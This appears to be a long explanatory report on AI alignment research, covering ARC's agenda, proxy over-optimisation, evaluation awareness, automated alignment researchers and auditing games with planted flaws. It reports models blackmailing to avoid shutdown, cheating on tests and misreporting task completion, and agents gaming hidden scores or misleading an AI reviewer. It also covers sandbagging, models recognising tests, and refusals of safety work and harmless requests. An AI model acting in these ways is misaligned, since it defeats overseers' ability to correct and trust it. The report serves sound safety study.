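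Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that an explanation has to account for. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest AI models. ARC says that matching sampling on this 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, sets out the plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict when it would stop, and train the model against those predicted failures. They might discover, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano thinks it very likely that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much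 harder than finding the pattern. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

Critics doubt that an explanation of a model's performance in training would cover scheming, since a scheming model may perform just as well as an honest one. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that ARC needs a method that reliably explains scheming without wasting effort on the countless other details that don't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its answers were much clearer and bolder than a year earlier, but doubted that the critic would find them more comforting. The results on trained networks don't yet settle the matter.

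Of these programmes, ARC's has the part that looks most suitable for a narrow system. Its researchers can generate as many small networks as they like, score each estimate against extensive sampling, and try again after a failure. They also don't have to describe the whole world. But even with a good estimator, they would only learn how often a network produces outputs of a given kind on a given range of inputs. Someone would still have to choose the inputs and write the function that identifies a deceptive output.

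## Why alignment has no direct ground truth

Engineers who cannot prove that something is safe usually test it. For example, they can park loaded lorries on a new bridge before it opens and measure how far it bends. The equivalent test of a powerful AI system would be to give it a real chance to do serious harm, but a system that failed the test would cause that harm.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) start from this difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Researchers cannot safely observe the behaviour that matters most, so they measure proxies and judge what the results imply about it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these judgements could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

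Alignment has a ground truth in one sense, because a system either would or wouldn't misuse a given opportunity. Researchers sometimes find out which, as they did from the Hugging Face incident, but they do so after the event and mostly when the system is misaligned. A single act of sabotage is enough to show misalignment, but a misaligned system could also behave well for years because it hasn't yet had the right opportunity.

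### Safe feedback and direct feedback

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between getting direct feedback and getting it safely. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the patients may die if it doesn't. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but may not predict what happens in a human body.

People who train AI systems to make money have several options between these extremes. A system could trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally try to raise the value of a whole company by any legal means. With each step, the feedback becomes more direct and the risk grows fairly smoothly. Griffin adds that this makes only the feedback safe, since a system trained this way could still be misaligned.

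He suspects alignment has no such series of steps. The direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. A safe substitute is to ask people whether alignment research looks good, but a system trained to win their approval may learn to produce research that only looks good.

Medicine has intermediate steps too, since doctors can start with small doses in a few volunteers. These early trials are informative because a small dose has much the same kind of effect as a large one. Low-stakes tests of an AI system are a poorer guide to how it will behave when the stakes are high, particularly if the system can tell that the stakes are low.

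### What researchers would have to estimate

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Agent *N* works with human researchers to study its successor, Agent *N* + 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into one estimate:

*P*(Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent *N* + 1, which helps to assess Agent *N* + 2. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each step is small enough for one agent to understand the next.

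Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the plan fails because the research contains serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. They set aside two other ways it could fail, which are that a scheming agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. If the errors go undetected, the developer goes ahead confidently on a mistaken assessment, whereas it would at least know it had failed if it found no solution.

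The estimate must also be calibrated, so about one in a hundred systems given a 1% risk of scheming should turn out to be scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration by comparing their forecasts with how often it rained. Alignment researchers would need to know which systems were scheming, and that is what they are trying to estimate.

Alignment researchers rely on proxies for evidence. They can test a model's honesty, study model organisms, or use probes to look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with safety work.

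This is reassuring about those four models in those tests. Anyone who uses it as evidence about a more capable successor has to decide how much the successor resembles the tested models and how much its real work will resemble the test, and no measurement settles either question.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following a 2024 post by Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for a specified experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it, as when they read the same paper and draw different conclusions.

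People can train AI systems on many fuzzy tasks without trouble. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, so they can train an AI system to do the same. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI systems write well because people likewise provide a reliable training signal for writing, and that this success is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge poorly.

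By one definition, a fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when many people judge the same work, but systematic ones don't because most of the judges err in the same direction.

Research on making AI more capable also involves fuzzy judgements. Nobody can be certain that a research idea is good before trying it, but Griffin points out that a good idea eventually produces better benchmark results. Alignment ideas also lead to benchmark results, but those benchmarks are proxies, so researchers still have to judge whether a better score means a better-aligned system.

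Giving AI agents the crisp tasks and people the fuzzy ones wouldn't completely solve the problem, because tasks that look crisp can require fuzzy judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another system into misbehaving. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what happened and how to present the results. A reviewer who sees only a low rate of misbehaviour may not know which of those choices produced it.

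### Why iteration may come too late

Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. The idea was sensible because the other waves they knew all travelled through something. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether and found none. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, didn't require an aether, and physicists eventually abandoned it.

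Bowkis and colleagues use this history to show both how badly expert judgement can fail and how science recovers. Physicists proposed hypotheses, built on them and revised those that turned out to be wrong. This process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology, where they are hard to verify with confidence, and the credibility of a whole field can fall as well as rise.

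The mistake about the aether did little damage while it lasted, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error. Iteration would then correct the error only after the harm, when it might be too late. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents have to do well on hard-to-supervise tasks the first time. They discuss two ways to do this, scalable oversight and training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill transfers, and consider both unproven.

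Their argument is strongest for errors whose first visible consequence would be a catastrophe. Many other alignment errors become visible without one. If a method for reducing dishonesty doesn't work, users will notice some of the lies, and the developer can try something else. Iteration can correct such errors much as it does in physics.

### Optimising a proxy until it stops working

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a proxy becomes less accurate as researchers optimise against it. They needed a known ground truth, so they defined it as the scores given by one large reward model (a network that scores a language model's answers). They then trained other reward models to imitate its judgements and used those as proxies.

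One way to optimise against a proxy is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The true score then followed a simple curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of selection, a similar curve fitted, with *β* log *d* in place of *βd*.

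Suppose that *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 answers gives *d* = 2 and a true score of 1, the highest possible. With more answers, the proxy score keeps rising but the true score falls. It drops to 0.75 with about 22,000 answers (*d* = 3) and to zero with about 24 million (*d* = 4), the same as with no selection.

Larger proxies held up better, but they followed the same pattern. The language models of 2022 were far weaker than current ones, so the fitted constants are mainly of historical interest. The design of the experiment still matters. Gao and his co-authors had defined the true score themselves, so they could see where it began to fall. Alignment researchers see only the proxy score and can't tell whether the true score has already peaked.

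More recent evidence comes from coding tasks that no one can complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the system cards (documents describing a new model's tests) that Anthropic and OpenAI published in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work. Both companies have since released newer models.

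UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. This suggests that AI systems also cheat on tasks that were not designed to be impossible. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by the AI risk non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in everyday use. In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's impression, but alignment research would involve tasks of this kind.

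Over-optimisation plausibly explains much of this behaviour, because engineers train these models to pass tests and to satisfy people who judge their answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the errors that survive training against human judgement tend to be those that people miss.

Developers can over-optimise an alignment test without training on it. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes, they are selecting for models that pass, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. The adjustments may well have fixed the problem, but passing becomes weaker evidence of that each time developers use the test to choose between versions.

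### Models that recognise a test

A proxy can also mislead if the system being tested recognises the test. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, so their speed at a camera is a poor guide to how fast they drive elsewhere. This can happen even if an AI system isn't scheming, because training may have taught it to be especially careful in situations that look like tests.

Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much more often than chance, though less reliably than people. A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, so researchers also need to know how much its behaviour changes.

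*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports some evidence from Anthropic on whether models hide misbehaviour when they recognise a test. Leike and his colleagues saw early signs that their models recognised evaluations, and estimated the effect by measuring the models' internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found a training dataset that was causing much of the awareness and removed it. The final model was much less aware of being tested and also much less misaligned. If the awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, reducing it should have made the test results worse.

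That is encouraging, but it concerns one company's models, as Leike acknowledges, and the measure of misalignment was a proxy. His best guess is that models' awareness of being tested has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress. *Alignment is not solved* gives no rates that outsiders could use to check this.

Disguising tests better may not solve the problem for more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`, a filename that the model under test can read. A human reviewer would probably catch that mistake. But models can identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognize a test from signs that no reviewer would think to check.

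Scheming would make the problem much worse. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is fairly optimistic about current models, but it warns that if models became schemers, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment. An analyst at Redwood Research was unsure whether the assessment techniques then in use would, on their own, reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

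### When ten studies count as one

Even if each study is sound, researchers can make mistakes when they combine the results. Ten studies that all suggest a new system isn't scheming are less reassuring if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that, before any study, the system is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe system always gets a favourable result, while a scheming system does so half the time.

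If the studies are independent, a scheming system has a (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 chance of passing all ten. Let *L* be this chance. Because the starting odds are even and a safe system always passes, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(scheming | ten favourable studies) = *L* / (1 + *L*) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every study looks favourable whatever the system is like. A scheming system's chance of passing all ten becomes:

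*L* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.201

The chance that the system is scheming is then 0.201/1.201, or about 17%. Treating the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
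| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely change the risk. A single favourable study that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce it from 17% to about 9%. Checking the assumption could reduce it further, to about 5% with only the original ten studies, if researchers became 95% sure that the assumption was true. The original studies are still useful without this check, since they would expose about 80% of scheming systems.

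For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the studies might all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like human characters. If the theory were wrong about the next system, the studies could all fail together. Studies can also share errors because the AI agents that produced them have the same training, or because the human reviewers have the same biases.

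Researchers can look for shared methods, but some connections are hard to find even by comparing every pair of studies. Suppose that either none or exactly two of three studies are wrong, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning that one study is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is wrong, but anyone who knows whether each of two studies is wrong can work out whether the third is.

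The connections between studies can also change. Several studies might assume that a system can't manipulate its own training. This may be true of every system so far, but if a new one learned to do it, all those studies would become unreliable at the same time. Choosing a few key studies makes the evidence easier to combine, but the result then depends on the judgement of whoever chose them, possibly an AI agent.

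Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as a way to map dependencies. These are diagrams that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. Such a network would have prevented the mistake in the worked example if someone had thought to include the shared assumption and had a reasonable idea of how likely it was to be false.

Current assessments are often much less explicit. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist read a 120-page system card full of statistics and struggled to see how they supported its conclusions about alignment. His best defence of the conclusions was that the developers might have had other, unwritten reasons. He was inclined to trust them to some extent, but outsiders can't check unpublished evidence for shared assumptions.

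### Visible mistakes and small steps

The main reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that feedback on alignment has so far been better than their argument suggests. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was cheating on coding tests and OpenAI's o3 was lying a lot. He became more optimistic as later models improved. His preferred measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still.

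Simple remedies often worked. Many early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, the measured rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5, and in January 2026 Leike reported that it had stayed there. He calls automated auditing very imperfect, but static tests and users' impressions also suggested improvement. Six months later, AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so the improvement hasn't extended to every kind of misbehaviour.

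*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* also reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. It treats the lack of significant scheming or collusion as perhaps the best news so far, because it lets developers use AI models to monitor other models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

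Small steps between models may preserve this feedback. According to Transformer, successive releases let researchers iterate instead of needing to get alignment right on the first try. Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge from a series of such improvements, with safeguards developing alongside it. If the ability to scheme also develops gradually, the first models to scheme should be bad at it, and researchers could catch them and learn from them.

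This is a good answer to the claim that alignment provides no feedback at all, but it depends on failures remaining visible. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that researchers have seen inner misalignment in practice, but not yet the conditions expected to make it hard, such as long-term training that favours systems with misaligned goals of their own.

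A small increase in capability can also bring a large increase in opportunity, because a developer might give a slightly better model control over far more computers or let it do work that nobody checks. The model would then face situations that its predecessor never faced, so the predecessor's good record would be weaker evidence of how the new model would behave. Developers could reduce this problem by extending access only as fast as capability grows, but this would slow deployment.

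Since the paper appeared in May 2026, readers have raised other objections, including that people will notice AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, the likely result is wasted effort more than false confidence. That seems plausible where people regularly find errors in the work, but they have no reason to discount work that relies on a shared assumption if that assumption has never caused a visible error.

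A reader who verifies robots and other physical machines thought the paper overstated the problem. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have tested, and add new ones as they discover them. The reader conceded that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and thought the hardest remaining problem was systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

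Griffin thinks much depends on whether alignment research contains tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Leike believes some such tasks already exist, because researchers have found ways to score several kinds of alignment work.

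## What happens when alignment problems are given a score

CASP's organisers could score protein predictions against measured structures that the entrants had never seen. Alignment researchers can do something similar by building a small version of a problem, so that they know the answer and can hide it from whoever is trying to find it. But a good score is informative about alignment only if the small problem resembles the real one.

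### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) describes a way to study a version of this problem now, by using a small language model to supervise a larger one. The small model, the teacher, first learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The student may do the task better than its teacher because it already has some knowledge of the task and doesn't have to copy every mistake.

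The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in shorter notation is:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the teacher's accuracy, and *S* is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. *C*, the ceiling, is the same student's accuracy when trained on correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

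In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to raise this number. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* puts the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000.

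The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. The 0.97 is also probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the hidden test set into a validation set (data for choosing between methods). Limiting submissions prevented abuse only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

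The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some used their scores to work out hidden labels. In a separate mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so it could ignore the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to prevent cheating. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the different, often harder problems meant to test whether a method generalised. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to cheat on.

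The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on the mathematics and coding tasks. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

The most realistic trial tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the student's predictions before training as a second source, and then trains the student on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task, but on Anthropic's data it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's predictions poorly and that a better technique might have worked. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas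 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

A high PGR is good evidence that a method works on the dataset that produced it, but weaker evidence that it would work for people supervising a superhuman system. The formula requires the ceiling, which researchers can calculate only because they have the correct answers. People may also make very different mistakes when judging such a system's work than a small model makes when judging chatbot replies. The students in these experiments were not scheming, and a scheming student could copy its teacher's mistakes on purpose. Burns and colleagues wrote that trusting these methods would require understanding when and why they work, and the score alone doesn't provide that understanding.

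### Ten alignment failures

PGR measures how well a student learns a task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents the more direct target of reducing misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure.

| Failure | What counts against the model | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Longer conversations built on false assumptions |
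| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Gaining power covertly or harmfully when it isn't needed | New text-based games |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false | New incentives to deceive |
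| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Stories about two people |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy in place of the user's real goal | Games that reward unethical choices |
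| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Some benchmarks use fixed rules to determine the right answers, and others rely on an AI judge. To avoid much of the difficulty of identifying deception, one benchmark asks a model a question neutrally and then asks it again under pressure. If the answers conflict, the model has contradicted its stated belief, which can be scored without guessing its intentions.

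For each failure, a team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Their best method for reducing deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

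Each benchmark's score is the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that the method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 40% to 70%, another from 60% to 80%, and a third from 80% to 82%. It has closed 50%, 50% and 10% of the headroom. The ordinary average is 37%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 29%. If the third benchmark had not improved, the overall score would have been zero, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting any one benchmark.

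For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This is stronger evidence than the 0.97 in the earlier study, because the agents could not search for methods that scored well on the held-out benchmarks. But each held-out benchmark was designed to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents could see. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

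Chen and colleagues also ran automated audits, the kind of test that Leike prefers, with a tool called Petri. The auditing model generates new scenarios, and the judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (most serious). The new methods lowered the ratings for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns.

The size of the improvement varied a great deal. In the three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection reduced the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, while the winning method for deception reduced it only from 7.5 to 5.7. The best deception method had closed 82% of the headroom on its benchmarks. The audit and benchmark scales aren't directly comparable, but the deception rating fell less than a third of the way to a perfect 1. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner.

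This suggests that past a certain point, higher benchmark scores may no longer indicate better behaviour, roughly as in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues are more cautious because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. That is too few to tell whether the benefit stops or just grows slowly, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

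The remedies may also have made the models less useful. Scores on an instruction-following test fell after the remedies for all ten failures were applied, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, which could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Chen and colleagues tested agents that had a single benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

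The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team improved its own benchmark score, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. An easy way to do well on a jailbreak benchmark is to refuse more requests of every kind. Some methods that the researchers rejected for this reason had achieved much more of the possible improvement than the accepted ones, and one rejected method left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests.

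These results count against turning alignment into a single number. Using several benchmarks helped because a method had to change something the benchmarks had in common. But this approach works only for failures that researchers understand well enough to test in several ways. Chen and colleagues also say it is hard to know in advance which benchmark will lead to methods that generalise.

### The agents and the 28 researchers

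For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method closed more of the headroom than the best human idea did.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. For each failure, the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas. Some of those 150 would score unusually well by chance, so the highest score exaggerates how good the method is.

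Timing provides a somewhat better comparison. On the four failures where a human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero, a team of agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The agents' early attempts were therefore worse than the best idea people produced without feedback. Much of the agents' advantage came from being able to try again, which fast scoring makes practical. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

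Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help them either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams a human idea to develop and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the results were similar. In another test, they gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea, but the agents soon converged on the same family of methods. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each started with a different research direction. People may still help with the search in some cases, but the evidence doesn't show that these agents needed an expert to tell them where to start.

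Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating, using another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm suspicious cases. They found 39 cases (2.4%) and excluded them from the reported results. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others had made training data that imitated a benchmark, or had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the monitor may share blind spots with the agents because both used the same model. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

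A smaller experiment was closer to how AI companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten failures. The agent was also optimising for the Petri audit itself, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent check.

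This evidence supports the claim that AI agents can find training methods that reduce known kinds of misbehaviour, and that the improvement extends to similar tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement lasts through long further training on other tasks, which a company would usually need to know.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

A sycophancy benchmark is useful only to someone who already suspects sycophancy. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know whether it has flaws nobody has thought to test for. An auditor might find several and still not know how many are left. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a way to measure how well auditors find such flaws. One group of researchers plants a flaw in a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows the right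 answer, it can score the auditors.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. To plant the flaw, they trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The biases look unrelated, but the model exploited them with one objective, to produce whatever reward models would rate highly. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective.

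People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, and Anthropic had an agent attempt the same game repeatedly. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many agents. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable. A different agent looked for any worrying behaviour in other models through hundreds of conversations. It found seven out of ten planted flaws, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

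*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and another AI model decides whether any of them is right.

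The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for examining the model's internals generally helped less. One tool meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these confessions.

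Finding evidence was often easier than understanding it. One model had been trained to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described exactly this behaviour but mistook it for sycophancy. Such mistakes are easy to catch in a benchmark with known answers, but in an audit of an ordinary model, "sycophancy" might have gone into the final report unchallenged.

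### False alarms and clean results

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and they approximated it by training models to underperform under certain conditions. Auditors from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three sound models. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

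The auditors found that retraining on a single correct example of the task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more successful test. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not accuse either of the two that were not saboteurs. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is reassuring about models that sabotage openly, but the sandbagging game is more relevant to models that hide what they are doing. Each test used five models, which is too few to give a reliable error rate.

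The detection rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a flaw, and auditors detect an existing flaw 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.42/1.42, or about 30%. With a detection rate of 22%, it falls only to about 44%. To do this calculation, developers need the detection rate for the kind of flaw their model might have, but the available rates were measured on deliberately planted flaws.

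### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the extra training that creates them changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might be more spread out. Models with planted flaws also tend to reveal them when asked, so researchers have to train them not to.

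But planted flaws could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also note that such a model could adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

*AuditBench* suggests that an agent's success at finding a flaw depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The replication of Marks and colleagues'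 game also supports this. The researchers tried to plant the same objective in the copy, but two ways of questioning that had sometimes revealed the original model's secret revealed almost nothing.

If different ways of planting the same behaviour can change the success rate this much, the rate for planted flaws is a poor estimate of the rate for natural ones. It is still useful for comparing tools, especially when one tool does better on many kinds of model. Auditors also find natural flaws, such as the unusual behaviour that Anthropic's agents helped to uncover in Claude 4, but there is no list of natural flaws to check for what the agents missed.

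### What can and cannot be scored

Researchers now have usable scores for many kinds of misbehaviour that they can define and provoke in a short test. AI agents can make real progress on these scores if they have to improve several at once and someone checks the results on a test they haven't optimised for. Researchers can also score auditing tools on how well they find planted flaws, and supervision methods on tasks with known answers.

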